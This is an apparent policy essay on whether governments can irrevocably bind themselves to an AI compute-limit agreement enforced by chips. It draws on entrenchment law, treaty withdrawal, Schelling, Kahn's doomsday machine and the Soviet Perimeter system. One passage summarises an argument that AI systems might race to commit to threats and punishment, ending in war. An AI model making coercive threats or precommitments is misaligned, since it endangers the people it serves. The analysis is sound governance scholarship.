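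The usual justification for not letting a legislature bind its successors is democratic. Voters give each legislature the same authority as the last, and they can't govern themselves if people they have since voted out still control the law. Later legislators also know things that earlier ones didn't. The legal scholar Julian Eule imagined that a legislature passed an entrenched law cutting off all money for nuclear weapons for ten years, and that a threat then appeared that only nuclear weapons could deter.

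Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule. They argue that every legislature burdens the next one, for instance by selling land or signing long contracts, and that some promises are valuable only if they are hard to break. A government can borrow more cheaply if lenders know that a bare majority can't cancel the debt. Posner and Vermeule also imagine a legislature that keeps bicycles out of a park by replacing its smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles has to pay for new paving, yet nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional. They see no good reason to treat a legal obstacle differently from a physical one.

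Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that this would let a simple majority in Congress pass what amounted to constitutional amendments. They would generally accept an entrenched law only if it had passed by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. A bicycle ban that passed with 51 percent of the vote but needed 67 percent for repeal would fail their test. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule never decide whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. Sterk is right that they leave this open, since they say only that the later legislature would be acting illegally.

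The critics have prevailed so far. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe Posner and Vermeule as a major exception to a near-consensus. But Levinson and Sachs also show that politicians often lock in policies without a formal barrier to repeal. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the American pension system, so that enough voters would defend it to stop opponents from abolishing it. New democracies in the late 1940s signed human rights agreements partly to restrain undemocratic successors. Courts rarely object to this "functional" entrenchment, although it can be just as effective as the formal kind.

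### Treaties in the United States

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, but Congress can later override it in domestic law with an ordinary statute. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, explains that judges first try to read the two so that they don't conflict. If that fails, they usually apply the later statute. The classic case is the US Supreme Court's *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). Importers of Dominican sugar argued that a treaty entitled them to the same exemption from duty as Hawaiian sugar. The justices found that the treaty did not promise this, and that a later tariff law would have prevailed anyway. Even when a statute overrides a treaty, the United States still owes the other country what it promised under international law.

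The U.S. Constitution doesn't say who may end a treaty. Justia's *Interpretation and Termination of Treaties as International Compacts* recounts that Congress ended the first ones in 1798, when it declared that the United States was no longer bound by its treaties with France. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, presidents in the nineteenth century generally asked for approval before ending a treaty, but by the 1940s they normally acted alone.

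When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. Four justices considered the question political, and a fifth thought the courts should wait until Congress as a whole had objected. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed a similar challenge to President Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

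Courts have therefore left presidents' power to withdraw from treaties unreviewed, but they have not established it as a right. It is also unclear whether Congress could remove that power by statute, which Broeg, in a law review article, treats as a separate question from the one in *Goldwater*. In 2019 Congress required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights. The Justice Department said this interfered with the president's exclusive authority. In December 2023 Congress went further and barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress.

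On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The order covered the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992 and which no country had left before. Legal experts said in Inside Climate News's *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* that environmental groups would probably sue, but no court is known to have ruled on the withdrawal.

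Nobody has settled how the United States could rejoin the UN climate treaty, either. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, think a future president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote. The law professor Michael Gerrard told E&E News, in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that courts might refuse to hear that question too. If Nevitt and Patel are right, the United States could leave and rejoin a treaty each time the presidency changed hands, without another vote in Congress. A rival deciding whether to limit its own AI development would then have good reason to want more assurance than a US signature on an agreement.

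### Promises that the government can break at a price

A government can also make a promise costly to break while keeping its power to change the law. In the 1980s, American regulators didn't have enough money to close all the failing savings banks, so they encouraged healthier banks and outside investors to take them over. In return, the buyers could count part of the purchase price, called supervisory goodwill, towards their required capital. In 1989 Congress banned this practice. Three of the banks sued. Regulators had already seized and liquidated two of them because the banks no longer had enough capital.

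In *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996), the government argued before the US Supreme Court that regulators could not bargain away Congress's power to make law. The leading opinion found that they had not, because Congress could still change the rules, but the government had agreed to bear the buyers' losses if Congress did. The government therefore owed damages, and the justices sent the case back to a lower court to set the amount (Justice Department, 1998).

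### Britain

Britain has no single constitutional document that ranks above ordinary statutes. In 1885 the jurist A. V. Dicey wrote that "there is no law that Parliament cannot change". Some statutes were meant to last forever, such as those that united England with Scotland and Ireland. Posner and Vermeule count them as successful entrenchments because they lasted longer than many constitutions before later Parliaments departed from them.

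A recent attempt lasted only eight years. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 generally required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. On 28 October 2019, the government's motion for one passed by 299 votes to 70, short of the 434 it needed. The next day, the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date regardless of the 2011 act. The bill needed only a simple majority.

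Courts have qualified Parliament's sovereignty without abolishing it. While Britain belonged to the European Union, judges set aside statutes that conflicted with European law because a 1972 act required them to. Parliament could still repeal that act, and eventually did. Judges have also said that Parliament must use clear words to repeal certain constitutional statutes, which prevents it from repealing them by accident.

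British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, although the Commons can delay ratification repeatedly. A treaty doesn't change domestic law until Parliament passes an act. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act before giving notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that people had under domestic law. Ministers might also need an act to leave an AI agreement that Parliament had written into domestic law, but this inference is uncertain because European law had an unusual status in Britain.

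### Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, binds later legislatures. Most amendments need two-thirds of both chambers of parliament, and no majority can abolish democracy, the division of the country into federal states or the protection of human dignity. *Constitutional Handcuffs* (Albert, 2017) describes a scale of entrenchment from provisional to permanent, and Germany's unamendable clauses are at the permanent end.

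Germany's debt brake is nearer the middle. Parliament added it to the Basic Law in 2009, limiting the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) to 0.35 percent of GDP. After the election of February 2025, the parties about to form a government wanted to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure. Two opposition parties, the AfD and the Left, had together won 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, the lower house, enough to block an amendment.

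Germany's outgoing Bundestag voted on 18 March 2025, a week before the new one convened, to loosen the constitutional limit on government borrowing. By 513 votes to 207, it exempted defence spending above 1 percent of GDP and allowed a separate infrastructure fund of €500 billion. The Constitutional Court had refused to stop the session, and the upper house approved the amendment three days later. The new Bundestag might have kept the old limit. Because a supermajority requirement protects whatever rule is in force, including a last-minute change, tightening the limit again now requires two-thirds of both chambers.

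Germany's rule for treaties is much like the American one. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court upheld a tax law that contradicted an earlier treaty with Turkey. It reasoned that power in a democracy is granted only for a limited time, so later legislatures must be able to revise what earlier ones decided.

### China

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, the power to ratify important treaties and withdraw from them. The Standing Committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the president acts on the Standing Committee's decisions. On paper, a Chinese leader has less freedom to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally than recent American presidents have claimed.

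In China, the Communist Party's leaders make the decision in practice. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 places foreign policy under the party's central leadership, and no court can strike down a law for violating the constitution. The leadership can even remove a constitutional limit on the leader, as it did in March 2018, when the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency.

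Other governments therefore learn little from Chinese ratification about what the leadership will do under pressure. They can expect fewer changes of government than in the United States, but they can't count on a legislature or court to hold the leadership to its promise. An American president can probably withdraw from a treaty unilaterally, and China's leaders can get the vote required to withdraw whenever they choose, so each country has reason to ask the other for more than a legal commitment.

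### The automatic budget cuts of 1985

In December 1985 Congress tried to bind itself with an automatic mechanism. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act set a ceiling on the federal deficit that would fall to zero by 1991. If the deficit forecast for the coming year exceeded the ceiling by more than a small margin, the Act would automatically cut spending, half from defence and half from other programmes, with Social Security and some others exempt. Supporters hoped the cuts would be so unpleasant that Congress would agree on a better budget to avoid them.

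The act still required someone to declare that the ceiling had been breached. Two budget offices made forecasts, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing agency, used them to calculate the cuts. The president then had to order exactly those cuts. The first cuts, totaling \$11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986.

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The justices held that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him from office. They did not consider whether Congress had delegated too much power. Congress passed a new law to confirm the first cuts, and in 1987 it gave control of the trigger to the president's budget office.

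Congress also relaxed the ceilings in 1987, when the old ones had become hard to meet. The table gives them in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Ceiling set in 1985 | Ceiling set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | | 0 | 255 |

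The trigger depended on forecasts, so optimistic assumptions could keep it from firing, and no cuts followed if the actual deficit was higher. Congress also moved a military payday from one fiscal year to another. In 1990, as a recession began, the law called for cuts of more than \$80 billion in a single year. Congress instead replaced the deficit ceilings with spending limits.

The act may have helped reduce the deficit, which fell from about 5 percent of GDP in 1986 to less than 3 percent in 1989, although economic growth also contributed. The legal scholar Paul Kahn criticised the act for constraining later Congresses, but Posner and Vermeule reply that it entrenched nothing, because a simple majority could change the ceilings at any time. If changing the ceilings had required a foreign government's signature, the cuts of 1990 might have gone ahead during a recession.

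### What a chip changes

No court has ruled on a chip that enforces an international agreement against its owner's government, so we can only infer how the rules described so far would apply to one. The rules themselves are mostly settled law, apart from the open questions about American treaty withdrawal.

When a legislature repeals a law, officials stop enforcing it. The House of Commons needed one day to get around the two-thirds rule, and Congress needed one statute to raise the deficit ceilings. But if Congress repealed the law behind an AI agreement, American chips would stay bound, as a state's chips would if it left without a stored release. Even a constitutional amendment wouldn't free them. The policy would be harder to undo than a constitutional provision, although Congress might have approved it by ordinary legislation.

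The rule against entrenchment probably wouldn't by itself forbid chips that require a foreign government's signature. Congress could still legally repeal the law, so the chips would be more like a gravel path laid by an earlier government than a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Levinson and Sachs's account suggests that courts would be reluctant to intervene. But a later majority can always pay to repave the path, whereas it can't get the foreign signature if the other government refuses to sign.

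The legal scholar Michael Klarman, whom Posner and Vermeule quote, argues that a majority may govern the present in ways that unavoidably affect the future, but shouldn't try to control the future when it doesn't need to. Opponents of the chips could say that the chips' whole purpose is to control later governments. Supporters could answer that a rival will limit its own AI development today only if it can rely on those later governments, so binding them serves the present too. This answer is convincing only if the rival would refuse a weaker commitment.

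The closest American precedent is *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would take no more of their reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. Congress later opened the land to settlers, and the tribes argued that there were too few valid signatures. The Supreme Court refused to intervene because it considered the matter political.

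Posner and Vermeule call this the closest the United States has come to a treaty that entrenches its own terms. The entrenchment failed because Congress could ignore the missing signatures, and the tribes lost their land. A chip would reject a new ruleset that lacked the required signatures. That would protect a weaker party against this kind of betrayal, but it would also prevent a legislature from changing course when it had a good reason to.

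The chip would also make Sterk's question about enforcement irrelevant. A judge can normally defeat an entrenched law by refusing to apply it, but the chip would enforce the rules automatically. An American judge could perhaps order an American official to sign a new ruleset, but could not order a Chinese official to do so.

### Delegation, property and emergencies

Opponents would probably argue that the agreement hands American lawmaking to foreigners. A federal appeals court raised a similar concern in 2006, in a case about the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, whose members meet regularly to decide how much of certain chemicals each country may use. An environmental group claimed that American regulators had allowed more of a pesticide than the members' decisions permitted. The judges held that these decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Otherwise, they said, Congress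 would have delegated lawmaking to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

New rulesets would resemble those decisions, except that chips would apply them without a court. The best reply is that the United States would be an approver, so no stricter rule could take effect without its signature. The Senate would also have consented to this procedure by approving the treaty. But this reply doesn't address other countries' power to veto looser rules, and it fails completely if a majority of approvers can outvote the United States.

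Germany's constitution expressly lets parliament transfer powers to international institutions, which makes delegation easier. But when the Constitutional Court approved the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2009, it stressed that Germany could still leave. An agreement whose chips made leaving impossible in practice would be harder to defend in Germany.

Chip owners might object that the government had taken their property. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that New York owed landlords compensation for making them accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings. A law that forced companies to attach guarantee processors to chips they already owned could raise the same issue. Requiring manufacturers to build the processor into new chips looks more like an ordinary product standard. In either case, owners who won would probably receive money, as the banks in *Winstar* did, and their chips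 would stay restricted.

*Winstar* also suggests a milder alternative to the lock. A government could promise to compensate the other parties if it left early, a legal version of the departure charge described above. The next legislature would keep its power to leave but would have to pay. But while American courts enforced the promise in *Winstar*, no court can reliably make a major power pay its rival.

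Emergencies raise the hardest objection, because Eule's hypothetical law about nuclear weapons closely resembles a ban on training a militarily useful AI model. An emergency doesn't free an American president from the law. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman return the steel mills he had seized to keep them running during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress could have authorised it within days, but it could not make a chip exceed a foreign-signed cap. A treaty can lawfully forbid something even in wartime, as the weapons conventions show. The new difficulty is that the president and Congress together could not set the limit aside in time.

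### Renewal by each new legislature

Supporters could meet much of the democratic objection by letting each new legislature decide again. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, and even the Constitution, to expire after a generation, so that the dead would not govern the living. James Madison answered in 1790 that people whose property depended on an expiring law would fight bitterly over what should replace it. A legislature must also act to keep an expiring policy, and a divided one may fail to do so.

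The default matters a great deal. These figures are invented. Suppose that each new Congress, elected every two years, has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to stay in, a 10 percent chance of agreeing to leave, and a 20 percent chance of deadlock. If the agreement lapses unless Congress renews it, the chance that it survives five Congresses is

$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17 .$$

If it continues unless Congress votes to leave, the chance is

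$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 .$$

The second default treats the agreement like an ordinary statute, which stays in force until Congress repeals it. But a vote to leave would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't make law without presenting it to the president. A simple majority of the new Congress could therefore remain bound against its will. Under the first default, either house could end the agreement by refusing to renew it, so a small group of legislators could demand concessions in exchange for their votes.

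Whichever default the parties chose, the chips would have to obey the legislature's decision, so the legislature should control the stored release, not the government alone. Rappaport and McGinnis's test would support requiring the same majority to leave as to join. If two-thirds of the Senate had approved the agreement, for example, two-thirds could activate the release. The other parties would then know how large a vote the United States needed to leave, but they would have to accept that a future Senate could activate the release without their consent.

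## When is an irrevocable commitment wise, and when is it a doomsday machine?

A stored release would let a later legislature free its country's chips. Without one, accepting the chips would be an irrevocable commitment. Two American nuclear strategists made the classic arguments about such commitments in books published in 1960. Thomas Schelling explained how giving up a choice can strengthen a bargainer, and Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine, which takes the idea too far.

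### How giving up a choice can help

Suppose a buyer would pay up to \$20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay \$16,000 but can't convincingly threaten to walk away over a higher price. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting \$5,000 if the price exceeds \$16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than \$21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller has to accept \$16,000 or lose the sale.

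The bet helps only if the seller finds out about it in time. Otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet also has to be hard to cancel. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to call it off. The third party might well accept, because it wins nothing from the bet if the buyer pays \$16,000. An AI ruleset has a similar weakness, since a state that wants to escape it can bribe or threaten the approvers whose signatures it needs.

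Governments already use this tactic. If Congress has fixed by law how far American negotiators may go and won't meet again in time to change the law, other countries gain little by holding out for more. The buyer uses commitment to win a larger share of the gains from a deal, whereas a state that accepted an AI ruleset would use it to reassure its rival enough to make a deal possible.

### Threats that leave something to chance

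A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Schelling's answer is the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the government risks an all-out war rather than promising to start one. It takes a step, such as sending troops into a limited war, after which neither side can be sure of preventing a larger one.

In a hypothetical conflict, an aggressor would gain 30 from seizing some territory, the defender would lose 60, and each would lose 1,000 in an all-out war. The defender would rather lose the territory than start that war, so a threat to start it isn't credible. But a 5 percent risk of all-out war carries an expected loss of only 50 for each side. The defender would accept that risk to avoid losing 60, and the aggressor would give up a gain of 30 to avoid it. If the aggressor goes ahead anyway, the defender has a 95 percent chance of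 escaping the war.

In Schelling's account, the risk rises when the other side becomes aggressive and falls when it relaxes. A faulty enforcement device also creates a risk that nobody controls, but its false triggers would hit states that obeyed the rules as well as those that broke them, so the states would bear the risk without getting much deterrence from it. Schelling also pointed out that a threat of destruction works only if it implies a promise not to destroy an opponent who complies, and every false trigger breaks that promise.

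Schelling's article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) calls for nuclear forces that don't have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

A doomsday machine is a device that automatically carries out a catastrophic threat and cannot be called off. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014) reprints part of the 1960 book that made the idea famous. Kahn imagined spending \$10 billion, about a fifth of the American defence budget at the time, on a device buried thousands of feet underground. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions, the device would destroy all human life.

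*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of highlights from Kahn's work, reports that he thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. A doomsday machine meets most of these criteria very well. Nobody could doubt that it would act, because no leader could lose the nerve to use it. Kahn thought it would make deterrence as likely to work as possible, apart from the danger of coding errors.

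The doomsday machine fails on control, because if deterrence broke down anyway, it would kill "too many people" and nobody could intervene. Kahn didn't think that having a person make the decision instead of a computer would be enough, because governments would not spend billions to give a few individuals the power to end the world. If forced to choose, most leaders would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender, than build the machine. Kahn had worried that some colonel would hear about it and order a design study, but everyone who heard about it rejected it.

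People felt much the same about less extreme systems. Wohlstetter reports that most people, when they had to choose between two nuclear forces, preferred the one that was safe against accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. The alternative was a force that an enemy could not destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of starting a war by accident.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that partly resembled Kahn's machine. It would launch a retaliatory strike if a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993) revealed it publicly in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it.

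According to Blair, the General Staff would activate the system in a crisis by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. Equipment there would check for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communication with the General Staff. If it found both, it would send a launch order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles, which would launch without any action by their crews.

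Accounts differ on how much the people in this chain could decide. Blair mentions a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures". A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, describes a handful of officers in a buried bunker who might have to decide whether to retaliate. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) describes a single man with a launch button. This matters because an officer who could refuse to launch would provide a real check, while a team that only operated the equipment would provide almost none.

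Two interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) are hard to reconcile. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, said in 1993 that his team had designed a trigger using seismic, light and radiation sensors. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on General Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had said that the system was in place and that nobody needed to push a button, though it would be switched on only in a crisis. The two men may have been describing different versions. If Surikov was right, Soviet commanders rejected full automation, much as Kahn would have expected.

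Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who learned from two people familiar with the system that it was supposed to stop an overeager leader from launching too early. A leader who received an uncertain warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. An automatic device can therefore give people more time to think, which would help in a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced.

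The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, even from its own chief arms negotiator. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine before announcing it, so the machine can't deter the attack that sets it off. Yarynich criticized Perimeter for the same reason, calling the secrecy "utter stupidity". The system could still calm Soviet leaders, because they knew about it. Similarly, a state that secretly limited its own chips might restrain its developers, but it would give its rivals no reason to do the same.

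The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In August 2019 the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand". They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave the president too little time to act, so the country might need an AI system that detected an attack and directed a response chosen in advance. The head of the Pentagon's AI centre, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, rejected the idea the following month. A common objection is that engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to test such a system.

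### The race to bind first

If binding oneself brings an advantage, each side has a reason to do it first. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely final. If a buyer and seller know each other's price limits, whoever makes the first such offer wins. But if they bargain by letter and the letters cross, the buyer may be bound to pay no more than \$16,000 and the seller to accept no less than \$19,000, so the sale falls through although both wanted it.

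The power to commit can hurt both sides. Suppose two states could gain \$4 billion from an agreement. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits, it takes \$3 billion and the other accepts \$1 billion. If both commit before hearing from each other, they get nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that the other side commits. In billions of dollars, committing is worth $3(1-q)$ and waiting is worth $q + 2(1-q)$, so committing is better only when $q$ is below one half. If neither state has an advantage over the other, each will commit half the time. A quarter of their negotiations will fail, and each state can expect \$1.5 billion, compared with \$2 billion if neither could commit.

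*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI systems that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such a system would threaten others whenever it expected them to give in, and would itself give in to credible threats. It would therefore have an incentive to commit as early as possible, before it had thought carefully. In one example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different standards of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

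One objection is that any intelligent system would foresee this outcome. Kokotajlo replies that everyone benefits if all wait to learn more, but each system may still do better by committing early. Agents that refuse to reward threats would be poor targets, which could also weaken the race. Kokotajlo describes the argument as "weakly held" and is not certain the problem is big.

Kahn had foreseen a similar race between states. The United States could program a doomsday machine with a list of everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, but the Soviet Union would hurry to publish its own list first. Kahn expected the two lists to clash immediately, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side from building a doomsday machine.

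A shared ruleset largely avoids this race because it takes effect only after the approvers have signed it, so no state can gain by installing its own version first. Governments could still race to commit themselves during the negotiations, for example by passing laws that forbid them to accept a cap below a certain level. If such commitments became binding only after a waiting period, governments could back down if their positions proved incompatible, although each might wait for the other to do so first.

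### Punishing and withholding

Kahn's machine and a chip with a compute limit are both automatic, but the machine punishes an act that has already happened by causing new harm, while the chip withholds the computation needed for the act. Schelling's example of a car left across a road is closer to the chip, because the parked car blocks the way but does no damage unless someone drives into it.

If a chip wrongly blocks a training run, the developer loses time until someone corrects the error. A mistaken nuclear strike can't be corrected, and most of its victims would have had no part in the dispute. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, that locks down if their outputs differ. Because a lockdown only withholds computation, the blocs can accept one in cases of doubt, whereas no sensible government would let a nuclear force launch because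 two computers disagreed.

A withholding device also doesn't depend on deterrence. It stops even a developer who has never heard of it, whereas a punishing device acts only after it has failed to deter a violation. If the punishing device responds to every violation with maximum force, it also gives a violator no reason to hold back. Schelling warned that a country facing all-out retaliation for any attack might as well begin with an all-out attack. A chip that blocks only the operations above the cap doesn't create this incentive to escalate.

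Withholding becomes punishment when a device blocks much more than the forbidden activity. A lockdown that turned off a country's hospitals and power grid along with one training run would be a punishment, and so would a tamper response that destroyed chips after a false alarm. A baseline ruleset keeps a compute limit closer to simple withholding.

### A test for irrevocability

The following test is illustrative. It uses seven quantities, with all harms and costs in the same unit:

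- $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the yearly risks of a violation without and with the device.
- $H$ is the harm done by a violation.
- $f$ is the number of false triggers per year, and $C$ is the cost of each.
- $s$ is the yearly chance of a crisis in which the rule is wrong, and $S$ is the cost of being unable to change it.

States should consider binding themselves if

$$(p_0 - p_1)H > fC + sS .$$

Suppose the device lowers the yearly risk of a violation from 0.10 to 0.04, and a violation does 100 units of harm. The device then prevents an expected $0.06 \times 100 = 6$ units of harm a year. Suppose also that a false trigger happens every other year and does 2 units of harm, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance of a crisis that does 50. The expected harm from these is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.02 \times 50 = 2$ units a year, so the device prevents more harm than it causes. If each false trigger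 did 100 units of harm, as it might with a punishing device, the expected harm would be 51 units a year.

| Device | Yearly gain | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds computation | 6 | 2 |
| Withholds computation, 3.65 false triggers a year | 6 | 8.3 |
| Withholds computation, 0.4 false triggers a year | 6 | 1.8 |
| Punishes | 6 | 51 |
| Punishes and prevents every violation | 10 | 51 |

The false-trigger rates come from the earlier example, in which a device had a rate of 3.65 with one check and 0.4 with two checks that shared a tenth of their causes of error. The withholding device fails with one check and passes with two. The punishing device fails even if it deters every violation.

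A very large $H$ could seem to justify almost any device. With the other figures unchanged, the punishing device would pass if a violation did more than 850 units of harm. But a doomsday machine does as much damage by mistake as the attack it is meant to prevent, or more. If $C$ equals $H$, then $H$ cancels out, and leaving aside the cost of crises, the condition becomes

$$p_0 - p_1 > f .$$

The number of attacks the machine prevents must exceed the number of catastrophes it causes by mistake. In the example, that allows at most one false trigger about every 17 years. A machine that acted on warnings alone would have far exceeded that limit, because two separate faults produced false warnings at NORAD within seven months in 1979 and 1980. Kahn's version would wait for actual explosions, which should make mistakes rarer, but each mistake would still be irreversible.

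### Passing the test isn't enough

The test compares an irrevocable device with no device, but states could also build one that officials can override. Without a device, the expected yearly loss from violations is 10. With the irrevocable device, the total expected loss is 6, of which 4 comes from violations and 2 from errors and crises. Suppose an override raises the risk of violation to 0.06, because governments would sometimes misuse it, but halves the cost of a false trigger and cuts the cost of a crisis from 50 to 5. The total is then $6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 6.6$, so the irrevocable device is slightly better. If the override raised the risk only to 0.05, the total would be 5.6, and the override would be better. The choice depends on how much temptation would remain if officials could intervene. As with currency pegs, the case for a rigid rule is stronger when temptation is strong and weaker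 when surprises are frequent.

The length of the commitment matters too. A 2 percent yearly chance of a crisis becomes a 33 percent chance over twenty years, and the yearly chance will probably rise as the rule ages. If the yearly chance doubled every year, the loss in the main example would be 2 in the first year, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and 9 in the fourth. In that case, the states should bind themselves for three years and then reconsider. Kahn also argued against long commitments because someone who wants to evade an arms agreement has as long as the agreement lasts to find a way, and can use research that its drafters never saw.

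The formula also assumes that rivals can see the commitment. A rival that can't verify a state's limits has no reason to accept limits of its own, so $p_1$ would be close to $p_0$ for the rival even if the device worked perfectly. Verification has to continue after the signing, because a state may later find a way to bypass its chips.

It also leaves out one-sided failure, in which one party escapes while the others remain bound. Suppose this has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of 300 to the states still bound. That adds 3 to the expected yearly loss from the withholding device, which still passes with a total of 5. At 2 percent it adds 6, and the device no longer passes. An irrevocable limit is therefore much safer if proof that one party has escaped releases everyone, though the parties would have to agree on what counts as proof.

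A compute limit can meet these conditions if its mistakes are easy to reverse, its term is short and all the parties are equally bound. Great danger alone isn't enough, since it may also make being bound by the wrong rule more harmful. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the test mostly helps governments identify which ones they disagree about.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States could deter each other from building dangerous AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in 2025 under the name "mutual assured AI malfunction". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a similar arrangement with its preferred plan, an internationally agreed halt. The threat of sabotage alone might keep AI development slow, and rivals would need to cooperate only a little.

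People would decide whether to attack, so they could investigate an alarm or make an exception for a harmless project. But the other side could doubt their threat, as it could doubt any threat that would hurt the side carrying it out. A government might hesitate to attack a nuclear power's data centre, and its rival might count on that hesitation. Schelling would probably have noticed that even limited sabotage could lead to a war neither side wanted, which makes the threat more frightening and also more dangerous to use.

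Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under a halt. They also doubt that it would be stable, because security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states monitor and sabotage the work. Large projects are probably visible and vulnerable now because they need many thousands of chips, but this could change. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, so they are likely to judge the alternatives harshly.

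Human judgement reduces the number of mistakes, but each one can still do great harm. Suppose the threat lowers the yearly risk of a violation from 0.10 to 0.06, which is a gain of 4 in the illustrative test. Suppose also that a mistaken attack does harm of 300 because it may start a war. The threat is then worthwhile only if officials launch a mistaken attack less than once every 75 years. A chip that produced the same gain, but whose false triggers each did harm of 2, could be worthwhile even with almost two errors a year.

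### What if the halt itself is the mistake?

The test includes the harm from errors and crises but omits any harm from a limit that works as intended. Advanced AI might cure diseases or make poor countries much richer, and people who would have benefited may die while a limit is in force. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would slow these benefits. They say the halt might have to last for decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that development can resume safely, and they rate the risk of locking in harmful conditions as moderate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives.

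This objection is weaker against a cap on the largest training runs, because smaller projects and approved models could continue. To include it in the test, let $D$ be the benefits lost each year. The condition becomes

$$(p_0 - p_1)H > fC + sS + D .$$

In the main example, the limit is justified as long as $D$ is less than 4. If $D$ is 2 and safety research halves the harm of a violation every five years, the gain starts at 6 and falls below the total cost of 4 after slightly less than three years. From then on the limit does more harm than good, and if it could not be removed, the loss would continue for as long as the chips lasted. If safety research made no progress, the same limit would still be justified decades later.

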